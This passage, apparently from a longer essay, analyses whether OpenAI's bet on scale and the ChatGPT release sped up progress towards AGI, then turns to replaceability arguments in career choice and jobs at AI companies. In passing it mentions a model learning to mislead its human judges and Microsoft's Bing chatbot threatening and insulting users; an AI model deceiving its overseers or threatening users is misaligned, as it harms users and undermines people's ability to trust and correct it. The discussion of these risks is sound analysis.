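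One commenter distinguished good effects that follow from a release from those that would not have happened without it. The commenter thought the public's alarm was probably the first kind, since it would have come anyway at the same level of capability, whereas OpenAI had made the race faster than it would otherwise have been. Another commenter mostly agreed, but thought Google was only about six months from releasing its own models, and that a gentler series of releases might have let people get used to AI without ever becoming alarmed.

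Another participant said that their view depended on how far computing power drives progress towards AGI, and described two deliberately oversimplified worlds.

In the compute-constrained world, AGI arrives when the price of computing falls far enough, and no lab can change that date. A lab that pushes ahead can only release earlier versions sooner, which gives researchers something to study and the public some warning. The participant thought OpenAI's capabilities work was strictly good in this world.

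In the insight-constrained world, the price of computing doesn't matter, and AGI arrives after the world has taken a number of steps, roughly in order. These steps include the transformer, training on human preferences, and the jump in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A lab that takes one step early brings every later step forward, including AGI. It also attracts people to the field by showing what is possible. In this world, the participant argued, OpenAI deserves no credit for the warning that came from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT would have happened eventually and OpenAI only made it happen with less time to spare.

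With some invented dates, the difference looks like this:

| | First good chatbot | AGI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the lab | 2028 | 2035 | 7 |
| With the lab, compute-constrained | 2023 | 2035 | 12 |
| With the lab, insight-constrained | 2023 | 2030 | 7 |

The lab makes the chatbot appear five years early in both worlds. In the compute-constrained world, this spreads the same progress over a longer period, so people get five more years to study the chatbot before AGI. In the insight-constrained world, AGI also comes five years sooner, so they get no extra time with it.

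The participant knew that both pictures were wrong, since more computing can make up for a weaker method and a better method needs less of it. They thought the real world was closer to the insight-constrained picture, so they judged OpenAI to have been mostly harmful. They gave it credit for publishing its plans, for keeping GPT-4's technical details secret, and for its charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and to help it instead. They gave it no credit for releasing its models, because almost any company with such a product would have sold it. They put OpenAI at perhaps the 90th percentile of the AGI companies that might have existed, but did not think this made up for three to seven lost years.

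That last comparison is weak because the participant took an estimate of how much later ChatGPT would have come, three to seven years, and counted it as years lost before AGI. The two are equal only in the insight-constrained world. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was partly an idea but mainly a decision to spend money, and falling prices would have made that decision easier every year. So the estimate could be right for ChatGPT but much too large for AGI.

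### Would extra years before language models have helped?

Another participant in the discussion questioned whether the lost years were worth much. Before large language models, they argued, alignment researchers often assumed that an AGI would work more like an ordinary computer program than like a human mind, and would pursue its goals in dangerously literal ways. Language models turned out to be quite different. If most of the earlier work was heading towards a dead end, more years of it would not have helped much, and solving the problem may need people who have learned from language models.

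The participant who had proposed the two worlds restated this in terms of preparation time, the period from when researchers can make real technical progress on alignment until AGI arrives. If language models mark the start of that period, OpenAI may have brought its start forward as well as its end. Its length is then the gap between language models and AGI, which the participant guessed was roughly fixed because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the development of AGI whenever they appear. If that guess is right, OpenAI made preparation time start and end earlier but left its length about the same.

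This helps OpenAI more than the participant seemed to allow. If the gap is fixed and earlier work is worthless, bringing both dates forward by five years takes away no useful preparation time. If a year of work before language models is worth a tenth of a year after them, the loss equals half a year of later work. The loss is the full five years only if early work was as useful as later work.

Paul Christiano, one of the OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy on its grant, has given some direct evidence that some safety research needed large models. In mid-2017 he and Radford tried training a small language model of an older design on human preferences, and the results weren't promising enough to pursue. He later expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to become interesting with medium-sized versions of GPT-3, but he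 underestimated the scale needed by about a factor of a hundred. In a slower field, a university group would have had trouble doing this research, however many years it had.

Recent opinion is also more favourable to language models. *How hard a problem is alignment* says its writer has become less pessimistic over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models, and explains why some earlier worries don't apply to them. But the writer also guesses that only 10 to 20 per cent of the work of alignment is done and that it probably won't be finished in time. If so, a few extra years would still be valuable, as long as they came after language models were developed.

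Governments could also have used extra years to prepare by writing laws or training officials, even without a chatbot to study. But if universities had led the field, it isn't obvious that many politicians would have seen a reason to do so.

### Christiano's defence of training on human feedback

All this was a practical question for Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous, he defended the work against the charge that it had made AI more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

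His main argument was that researchers had to make the simple version of training AI on human judgements work before they could study its deeper problems. Most of the researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the ways it might fail later, such as a model learning to mislead its judges.

On the harm, he argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. Avoiding it would have added to the overhang, he argued, because people would have underestimated what their models could do for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Similarly,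 if companies hold back from large training runs now, they have more room to scale up quickly later. He preferred a world in which a training run for transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because in the cheaper world companies could still suddenly increase their spending tenfold.

He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, partly because most useful safety work happens when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. In a footnote he made a wild guess that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

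Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that alignment research speeds up the development of very capable models, because making AI systems controllable also makes them easier to sell and to use in war. He thinks most of the danger comes from the power such models give people, and a smaller part from models acting on their own. If he is right, making a product safer could do more harm than good, even if it really is safer. Christiano replied to the 2023 version of this complaint that deliberately keeping AI bad at doing what people want seemed unwise, a bit like opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn voters against taxation.

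### Conjecture's reply

In February 2023 Conjecture called two of Christiano's arguments dangerous. The first was that speeding up capabilities does little harm if others would soon do the same work, and the second was that people should close overhangs to avoid surprises.

Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Models already had an unused ability to reason step by step when a few people knew about it and the big labs did not. Making it public closed that overhang, and labs then trained their next models to be better at it. Conjecture also argued that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which model. A trick that is harmless on GPT-3 might be dangerous on a successor, and developers who already know it will build it in from the start.

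It added that capabilities work brings much more money and prestige than alignment work, so people will find arguments for capabilities work faster and like them more. A single group can also act on such an argument without anyone else's agreement. It therefore argued that the case for any acceleration needs to be overwhelming.

Much of the later argument was about a graph. Conjecture drew an exponential curve of AI progress and a second curve with an early boost that was meant to be small, and the boosted curve reached the level of a lethal AGI much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, pointed out that the boost as drawn was worth a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

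On an exponential curve, capability at time t is C₀ × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. A discovery that raises capability by 10 per cent moves the curve forward by d × log₂(1.1), or about 0.14 doubling times. If capability doubles every year, that is about 50 days. Every later milestone then arrives that much earlier, however distant it is, even though the absolute gap in capability between the two curves keeps growing. So an acceleration should be measured by how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

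A commenter who had joined OpenAI wondered whether an early boost might save more time if capability grows faster than exponentially. An early boost can save more calendar time than a late one. Suppose capability is on course to become infinite in 20 years, and a 10 per cent rise in capability cuts the remaining time by a factor of 1.1. A 10 per cent boost now then saves 1.8 years, while the same boost with five years left saves under six months. But the field would have needed those same 1.8 years to make the early progress itself, so Shah's rule still holds. A small lead grows into a larger one only if something else happens, such as the lead attracting money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

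Someone writing for Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people of compounding, and that at 20 per cent a year, $2 billion of extra investment is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. The money does compound this way, but it doesn't follow that AGI comes any earlier than the first year's lead implies.

### When a lead shrinks

Replying to Conjecture in the comments, Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Some causes of progress, including cheaper chips, training new researchers and building products, take time. They speed up when AI looks more impressive, but by less than the full year.

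He also thought that a later year was worth more than an earlier one, because more people take the risk seriously and their research is more useful. Let r be the share of the lost time that comes back later, and let v be the value of a later year compared with one now. Then

net gain from a year's acceleration = r × v − 1

in units of a present year. With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain is exactly zero. If a quarter of the time comes back, later years have to be four times as valuable to break even.

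He didn't use this to defend everything OpenAI had done. He thought faster progress had probably stopped being good around GPT-3. He also thought the world would have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, because there would have been more time to respond and progress afterwards would have been slower. By 2023 he thought further speed was probably harmful, though less so than people assumed, and he allowed that he might later find even this view too pessimistic. Conjecture's staff agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at GPT-2. The two sides were therefore closer than the title of Conjecture's post suggests, and both put the turning point very near the time when the university-led world diverges from ours.

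The commenter from OpenAI then tried to say when closing an overhang is clearly good. It must be extremely likely that somebody will close it eventually, and closing it early must not affect later progress. That means nobody invests more because of an impressive demonstration, nobody has extra ideas because they had longer to play with the model, and the overhang isn't the only thing holding AGI back.

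The commenter illustrated this with an imaginary button. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in ten years. Pressing the button makes five years of progress happen at once, then stops all progress for five years, after which it continues as before. AGI still arrives in year ten, but safety researchers get five extra years with the intermediate systems, so pressing the button is clearly good. At the other extreme, if today's models need only one unused trick to become AGI, anyone who publishes it brings AGI forward to today. The commenter thought the harm outweighed the benefit in most real cases. Shah objected that the commenter had asserted this without arguing for it. He agreed that losing time for alignment was bad, but said it had to be weighed against the benefit of a smaller overhang.

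ChatGPT fails the second condition badly, since it led investors to spend more and millions of people to look for new uses for it. But the conditions describe when closing an overhang is *clearly* good, so failing them only means that someone has to estimate the harms and benefits.

In the same thread, someone from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described preliminary evidence on whether a burst of progress causes a slower period afterwards. The group compared two simple models of past advances in AI and other technologies. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on time and an unusually large advance is a lucky draw, so progress afterwards looks slow until the trend catches up. In the second, advances happen at random times and each adds to the last, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer. The second model fitted the data better, because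 a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That counts against Christiano's view, but the dataset was small, nobody had done careful statistics, and most of the trends were still exponential, so the work provides little evidence about what happens when a technology starts to run out of easy gains.

A slowdown in AI progress after 2026 would be a better test. Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, forecast in 2026 that progress would slow appreciably from 2027, partly because he thought reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks where a computer can check the answer and companies care enough to train for them. If he is right, some people will see this as the slowdown that Christiano expected early spending to cause. But progress could also slow because a method had reached its limit, which would have happened whenever somebody used it,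 and the two causes would be hard to tell apart.

### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

People on both sides have put numbers on OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who ran the Lightcone offices in Berkeley, thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought the release set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities. He denied that anyone else was about to do the same. He said a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

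Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to OpenAI having trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, to its being easy to access, and to how few people had realised how much language models had improved. He thought that training it on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought that people would have learned what the models could do anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He accepted that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision, but not that it had caused $10 billion of investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If every event that helped AI along got that much credit, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the actual total.

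Habryka based the $10 billion figure on total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting everything from start-ups to internal spending at companies like Google. He thought investment might easily differ by 50 per cent from one year to another, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. On these figures, products would account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8 to 20 per cent of that to reach $10 billion. Another participant thought the totals looked inflated, since $50 billion at one company would pay for about 55,000 new staff and their equipment. A smaller total would also reduce Habryka's estimate.

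With AI investment defined this broadly, Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure, which he treated as an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He thought this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race.

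Christiano's and Habryka's estimates are closer together than their argument suggested. GPT-4 came out about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have drawn the world's attention to AI without ChatGPT, and half of that lead lasts until AGI, as Christiano suggested in his answer to Conjecture, AGI would come seven or eight weeks early. That is closer to Habryka's lower figure than to Christiano's upper one.

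Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it soon began threatening and insulting users. This reopened the question of RLHF's part in the acceleration. An outside guess was that Microsoft had built the chatbot without RLHF. Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that chatbots weren't commercially viable without RLHF, and so that RLHF had mattered a great deal. Others pointed out that two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained mostly on good examples and the other with RLHF, differed only modestly on standard tests. But those tests don't involve thousands of people trying to make the model misbehave, so they may miss how useful RLHF was to a company worried about its reputation. The dispute affects how much blame Christiano's research deserves, but hardly changes the estimate for the release.

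Habryka also worried about regulation, which a date for AGI doesn't reflect. With Microsoft and Google both committed, more large companies were in the race, and he thought governments would find it harder to regulate them. One reply was that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and that a public frightened by sudden advances might support regulation more.

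The estimated delay is a few weeks without ChatGPT and three to seven years without OpenAI's bet on scale because the two counterfactuals remove different things. Without the ChatGPT release in November 2022, GPT-3, a finished GPT-4 and Google's own large models would still exist, so others would have little to rediscover. Without the bet on GPT-3, others would lack the example that led them to build such models, which is the change the university-led baseline needs. If half of that longer delay carried through to AGI, AGI would come one and a half to three and a half years later. Christiano suggested half for a one-year lead, but that is probably too high here, because a longer delay gives cheaper chips and a sudden rush of spending more time to make up the difference.

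## Replaceability in career choice: the argument and its revision

Legg thought that much of what DeepMind did would soon have happened anyway, and Christiano thought that other people would have developed RLHF. Both appealed to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person or organisation had not. The idea received its fullest treatment in discussions of individual career choice, and the people who did most to spread it there later retracted part of it.

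### Sophie and her replacement

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their work. One of its founders, the Oxford philosopher MacAskill, set out the replaceability argument in a journal article, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagined a graduate called Sophie who has two job offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a job paying an average of $150,000 a year and give away two thirds of it.

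Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity. Charity jobs are competitive, though, and if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else. If that person were slightly less efficient and saved nine lives a week, Sophie would add only one by taking the job, although it is natural to credit her with all ten.

By contrast, nearly all the good her donations do depends on her, because a typical person taking the lucrative job in her place would give very little away. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could pay for two charity workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done in the charity job would have happened anyway. On those guesses, giving is 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as effective as taking the charity job. Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two, and most of the advantage comes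 from being able to choose a better charity.

He then applied the same reasoning to harm. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is an engineering job at a petrochemical company that contributes to climate change. If she refuses, another engineer will take the job and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide as before. It might even emit more, because Sophie cares about the harm and the typical engineer in that industry does not. So taking the job makes nobody worse off and helps the people who receive her donations. MacAskill thought that the world's poorest people, if they knew all this, would ask her to take it.

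### Where MacAskill drew the line

MacAskill did not think this could justify what he called reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. He argued that few morally sensitive people could bring themselves to do such work, and that anyone who did would risk discrediting the idea of earning money to give away. He also thought there were strong non-consequentialist objections, which don't depend on how much good or harm results overall.

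He gave conditions under which harm need not rule out jobs that are merely controversial, such as those in oil, arms or parts of finance. One is that the work leaves none of its supposed victims worse off than they would otherwise have been, as with the petrochemical job. He compared such work to the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 case, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one man whom somebody else would otherwise kill. Williams thought Jim should probably kill the man, but objected to how easily utilitarians reach that answer.

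Another condition covers jobs that change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat hurts poor people by making prices less stable, and they are different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thought she could still take the job if she did not intend the harm and did less of it than her replacement, or if her donations did far more good than her trades did harm. His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

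Schindler fits the argument better than Sophie, the petrochemical engineer, because he made sure his factories produced less. MacAskill saw no reason to think Sophie would cause more emissions than her replacement. But a company normally offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, which is a reason to think she would make the company more productive than her replacement would. She could do the work badly on purpose, but then she might lose the salary that pays for her donations.

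A writer on the blog of the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, suspected that replaceability was why MacAskill did not count the harm done in finance as a further reason to choose another career. The post quotes Allen, a Wall Street veteran, who asked how much everybody who turned mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage, and answered, "More than they have ever made." MacAskill could accept this and still reply that one trader who stayed out of finance would prevent almost none of the damage.

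### What Todd took back

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, had already found a flaw in subtracting nine from ten, a method he called the Simple Analysis in his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). The subtraction leaves out what happens after Sophie displaces someone. That person goes to another job and may displace someone there, who then displaces someone else. Todd called this the Iteration Effect and proposed a Sophisticated Analysis that follows the whole chain.

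Suppose Sophie, who saves ten lives a week, displaces Anna, who saves nine wherever she works. Anna moves to a second charity and displaces David, who saves seven. David moves to a third and displaces Clara, who saves four and leaves charity work. The three charities save 10 + 9 + 7 = 26 lives a week with Sophie and 9 + 7 + 4 = 20 without her, so she adds six, whereas the Simple Analysis gives one (10 − 9). Anna and David appear in both sums and cancel out, so Sophie's effect is her output minus that of Clara, the last person displaced, plus whatever good Clara goes on to do.

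A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum tested the simple comparison by simulating 10,000 choices between two fields. The people in both were equally talented, but one field had a tenth as many people and jobs. When the simulation counted everybody's output, the larger field was the better choice about half the time. Someone who looked only at their immediate replacement chose it 26 per cent of the time, because the next-best person in a small field tends to be much worse.

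Todd publicly retreated in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the basic argument was good, but said people misused it in two ways. Some ignored the direct harm of a job, reasoning that someone else would do it if they didn't. Others ignored the direct good, and concluded that working for an excellent non-profit would achieve little. Both groups treated their effect as roughly zero, when the argument shows only that it is smaller than it looks. Todd pointed out that even if replaceability halves the harm a person does by taking a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large.

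He gave several reasons why the remaining effect might be large. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, in which case Sophie accounts for all ten lives saved each week. Even if there is a replacement, the employer presumably chose Sophie because she was the best candidate, and organisations often say that good people are hard to find. If the next candidate would save only three lives a week, Sophie adds seven. The displaced person can also do something else, which may be useful or harmful. An engineer who loses a petrochemical job to Sophie might become a teacher or take the same skills to another oil company.

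Todd apologised for how 80,000 Hours had presented replaceability in its early days, when it sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero and used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. He worried that people had turned down work at high-impact organisations as a result, including at 80,000 Hours. The misunderstanding seems to have lasted. In *replaceability v contextualized worthiness 1*, someone who advises people in the effective altruism movement reports that clients still use the concept to question whether they should take or stay in a role.

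He kept the point about donations. Hardly anyone gives away 30 per cent of their income, so a replacement almost certainly wouldn't. Otherwise he advised people to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, or to consider things that are easier to judge, such as how well they suit the job. Someone who suits a job unusually well is probably hard to replace.

### How many jobs does one more worker add?

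Todd's reasons explain why the effect might be large, but not how large it is. Economics can help estimate one part of it, the number of people who end up doing the work.

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes firms that hire by threshold, taking every applicant who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which he did not consider unethical. At such a firm, one more qualified applicant means one more employee, so someone who turns the job down leaves the firm with fewer people.

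Most firms respond to wages, so the answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do a job falls when the wage falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers that firms want rises after the same fall.

Suppose that N people do a certain job and one more becomes willing to do it. The wage falls by a tiny fraction, x. About e_s × N × x of the existing workers leave for something else, and firms create about e_d × N × x new posts. The market settles when the new posts equal the newcomer minus the people who left:

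e_d × N × x = 1 − e_s × N × x

This gives N × x = 1/(e_s + e_d), and so

rise in employment = e_d/(e_s + e_d)

As an illustration, if the elasticity of labour demand (e_d) is 3 and the elasticity of labour supply (e_s) is 0.5, one more willing worker raises employment by 3/3.5, or about 0.86 of a worker. If the two values are swapped, the rise is only about 0.14. The formula can therefore support either side of an argument about replaceability until the elasticities are known.

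MacAskill and Todd had asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan to work out what mainstream economics implied. His answer, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), was that a new entrant adds between zero and one job, and exactly half a job if the two elasticities are equal. He found little research on elasticities in particular occupations, so he reasoned from how each one works and reached some tentative conclusions:

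| Kind of work | Jobs added by one more entrant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of training places, such as barristers in the UK | About 0 | The number of places doesn't respond |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Qualified doctors | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Neither supply nor demand responds much to pay |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | People who want this work seldom leave when pay falls |
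| Highly specialised jobs | Close to 1 | Employers can't find enough suitable people |

On these estimates, the replaceability argument applies better to jobs in finance than to jobs in charities. This counts against MacAskill's original example, which assumed that the charity worker was the replaceable one. The estimates fit his wheat trader example a little better.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argued that if 1,000 extra workers would have an effect, one worker has a thousandth of that effect on average. This was a reply to the doubt that any firm notices a single extra worker. Usually one more applicant changes nothing, but occasionally one is enough to make a firm expand.

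Christiano, commenting on Kuhn's post, agreed that appealing to replaceability had made many people's analysis worse. But he doubted that threshold hiring made the elasticity of demand infinite, because somebody has to set the threshold. People in finance had told him that returns to this kind of work diminish across the sector. As more people enter, he expected firms to raise the standard slowly, which would offset part of each newcomer's effect. Kuhn had also argued that hiring is too opaque to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano accepted this as a reason to distrust simple models, but did not see why it favoured assuming that each new worker adds exactly one to the total.

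In the same comments, Todd estimated that a person entering a field usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs, and noted that the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth. The two reductions multiply. If an extra worker achieves 60 per cent as much as the average one, and entering the field adds half a job, the true effect is 30 per cent of what it seems. Todd did not think this made a worker's contribution negligible, and he denied that 80,000 Hours had ever said it was. That denial is hard to reconcile with the apology.

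### Harm that somebody else would have done

Even when a person is completely replaceable, many people would think it wrong to take a harmful job. Williams gave the example of George, a chemist opposed to chemical weapons, who could take a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, someone else will do the work with far more zeal. Anyone who counts only the outcome should want George to accept, but Williams argued that George's deep commitments give him a strong ethical reason to refuse.

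MacAskill granted this about George but thought it didn't apply to many graduates. Some have no deep objection to the industry they are considering, and others are young enough to be still deciding what they believe. A commitment can also rest on a mistake. A campaigner may hate oil companies because she cares about the climate, but if working for one and donating her salary would do most for the climate, he thought integrity required her to reconsider. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill's reply assumes that the campaigner has correctly estimated the effects of taking the job, including what the company would have done without her, and Todd's reasons for caution apply to that estimate too.

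In Todd's own example, which does not depend on anyone's commitments, a hit man is about to shoot someone, and it is still wrong to shoot the victim just beforehand. The victim would certainly have been killed anyway and loses almost nothing, yet most non-consequentialist theories forbid the killing. Jim's case seems different because he saves 19 people. So making nobody worse off doesn't seem to be enough to justify a harmful act, and much of the justification in MacAskill's cases has to come from Sophie's donations.

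Long before anyone applied this kind of excuse to career advice, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) argued that most people would be reluctant to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it was hard to challenge for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He treated it as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant. Another is that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter, which he illustrated with his best-known example, a village of 100 people with 100 beans each. If 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any single bandit took, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover's Principle of Divisibility counts each bean as a fraction of the harm, much as O'Keeffe-O'Donovan counted one worker as a thousandth of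 1,000.

The principle deals with small harms but not with replacement. If a reserve bandit will replace anyone who refuses, the villagers lose just as many beans. Refusing could still influence other people. Glover wrote, in a sentence that Stafforini quotes on his website, that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". If enough bandits refused, the reserve might refuse too.

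People may also abuse a sound argument. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, describes the worry that people would excuse terrible behaviour by claiming it makes no difference, and the proposed remedy of telling only a few people about the idea. Todd came close to this remedy when he wrote in his apology that it might have been better not to draw attention to replaceability.

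80,000 Hours has since become more cautious about harmful work. In his thesis, Todd had argued that a job's consequences usually determine which career is ethically preferable, and that moral rules against doing harm are often outweighed. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017 and co-written by MacAskill, advises against taking a career for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm. Its reasons apply even to someone who expects that another person would otherwise do the job. Harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation, and encourage others to do such work. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or status. And since only about 24 per cent of the 931 philosophers in one survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, it seems unwise to act as though it were certainly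 true.

### Taking a job at an AI company

The same reasoning applies to jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) says the answer is complicated. It considers the argument that someone who takes a slightly harmful job there makes no real difference, because so many others apply, and finds it weak. An offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent, so one more able applicant probably increases the total amount of work done. The article also repeats the moral objection to doing harm that would happen anyway.

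This puts AI companies near the bottom row of O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's table, where an entrant adds close to one job. That seems right for researchers with rare skills, but it is less clear for the many other roles, such as recruitment or office software, where the companies can draw on a large pool of people. Researchers also need computing power, so an extra one may add less than the average researcher if chips are scarce.

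80,000 Hours' advice depends mostly on the role. It recommends avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards AI that could transform society, unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel "awesome" about it. Such work includes training larger models and improving their design, as well as sales, marketing, fund-raising and human resources. It favours research on alignment and interpretability, work on company safety policies, and information security. Preventing the theft of a powerful model is probably useful whoever owns it, whereas the value of communications work depends on the company it promotes.

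80,000 Hours was a little less concerned in June 2023, when it suggested that many roles advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and might be beneficial. It now says that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies seem likely to accelerate progress. It also discloses a connection that could bias it in the companies' favor: Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, and his wife owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

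One of the people whom 80,000 Hours consulted defended taking a capabilities job to gain experience, arguing that one more researcher would add little to the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so the addition would be only a six-thousandth. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts. The harm also depends on how much the whole field speeds up AGI. If the group's work in one year brought AGI forward by six months, an average member's share would be about 44 minutes. That is a tiny change in timing, but some people might still think it too much if it affected everybody alive. A researcher whom a leading lab competes to hire would also probably contribute more than average.

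Some critics think this advice is far too permissive. In the comments on the 2023 version, one of them compared the question to asking whether to work at a leading oil company, or on the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10 per cent chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. 80,000 Hours replied that greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons are more clearly harmful than progress in AI, and that a careful AI project could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill's original argument would have allowed some people to take the oil job.

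Another critic complained that the 80,000 Hours job board listed jobs such as IT support at OpenAI under AI safety. Someone replied by asking whether the companies should fill their safety roles with less capable or less worried people, which might happen if worried people stayed away. The critic answered that if a safety job was nearly ceremonial, it would be better if the company left it unfilled and openly admitted that it was racing ahead.

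*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises against taking any job at these companies. It argues that most safety work there either helps the company to keep scaling or gives it an excuse to, without solving the hard parts of alignment. Tests for dangerous abilities, for example, can become targets for improving the next product. The post breaks the claim "better me than the alternative" into three assumptions: that the applicant won't advance capabilities more than another engineer would, that they will improve safety, and that there is nothing better to do outside, such as work on policy. It accepts that the first may be true, but its writer would not want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

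The first two assumptions can both hold when the skills differ. A security engineer might be much better than the next candidate at protecting a model and no better at training one. The assumptions are harder to combine in alignment research, where the same result often makes a model both safer and more useful. If the critic is right that this research mostly helps companies scale, a brilliant alignment researcher does more harm than a mediocre one, and Todd's point about the top candidate becomes a reason to refuse the job. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of the research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which parts do.

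The critic would rather people with technical skills worked at independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, though these groups could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access.

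## From a replaceable worker to a replaceable lab

People who say that somebody else would have built GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't are making the same argument about a company that MacAskill made about a graduate choosing a job. Todd later warned that a replacement may be worse or slower, or may not exist, and this applies to companies too. But the calculation is different for a company, because a new lab adds to the demand for labour, while a worker entering a field adds to the supply.

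### How many researchers does a new lab add?

Suppose that N people do AI research and a new lab wants to hire H of them. It has to bid for them, so pay across the field rises by a small fraction, x. The higher pay draws in about e_s × N × x people from other kinds of work, where e_s is the elasticity of supply. It also leads other employers to cut about e_d × N × x posts, where e_d is the elasticity of demand. The newcomers and the people released by other employers together fill the lab's posts:

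H = e_s × N × x + e_d × N × x

This gives N × x = H/(e_s + e_d), and so

rise in employment = H × e_s/(e_s + e_d)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, a new lab hires 100, and the elasticity of demand is 3. Soon after the lab opens, the elasticity of supply might be 0.5, because few people can become AI researchers quickly. It might rise to 2 after some years, once students have chosen their courses in response to the pay.

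| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | People new to the field | People taken from other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 14 | 86 |
| 2 | 2% | 40 | 60 |

This arithmetic uses invented elasticities for illustration and is not a result from the literature on AI labs. Kuhn gave the same two fractions, e_d/(e_s + e_d) and e_s/(e_s + e_d), but used them to divide the gains from one more applicant between applicants and firms.

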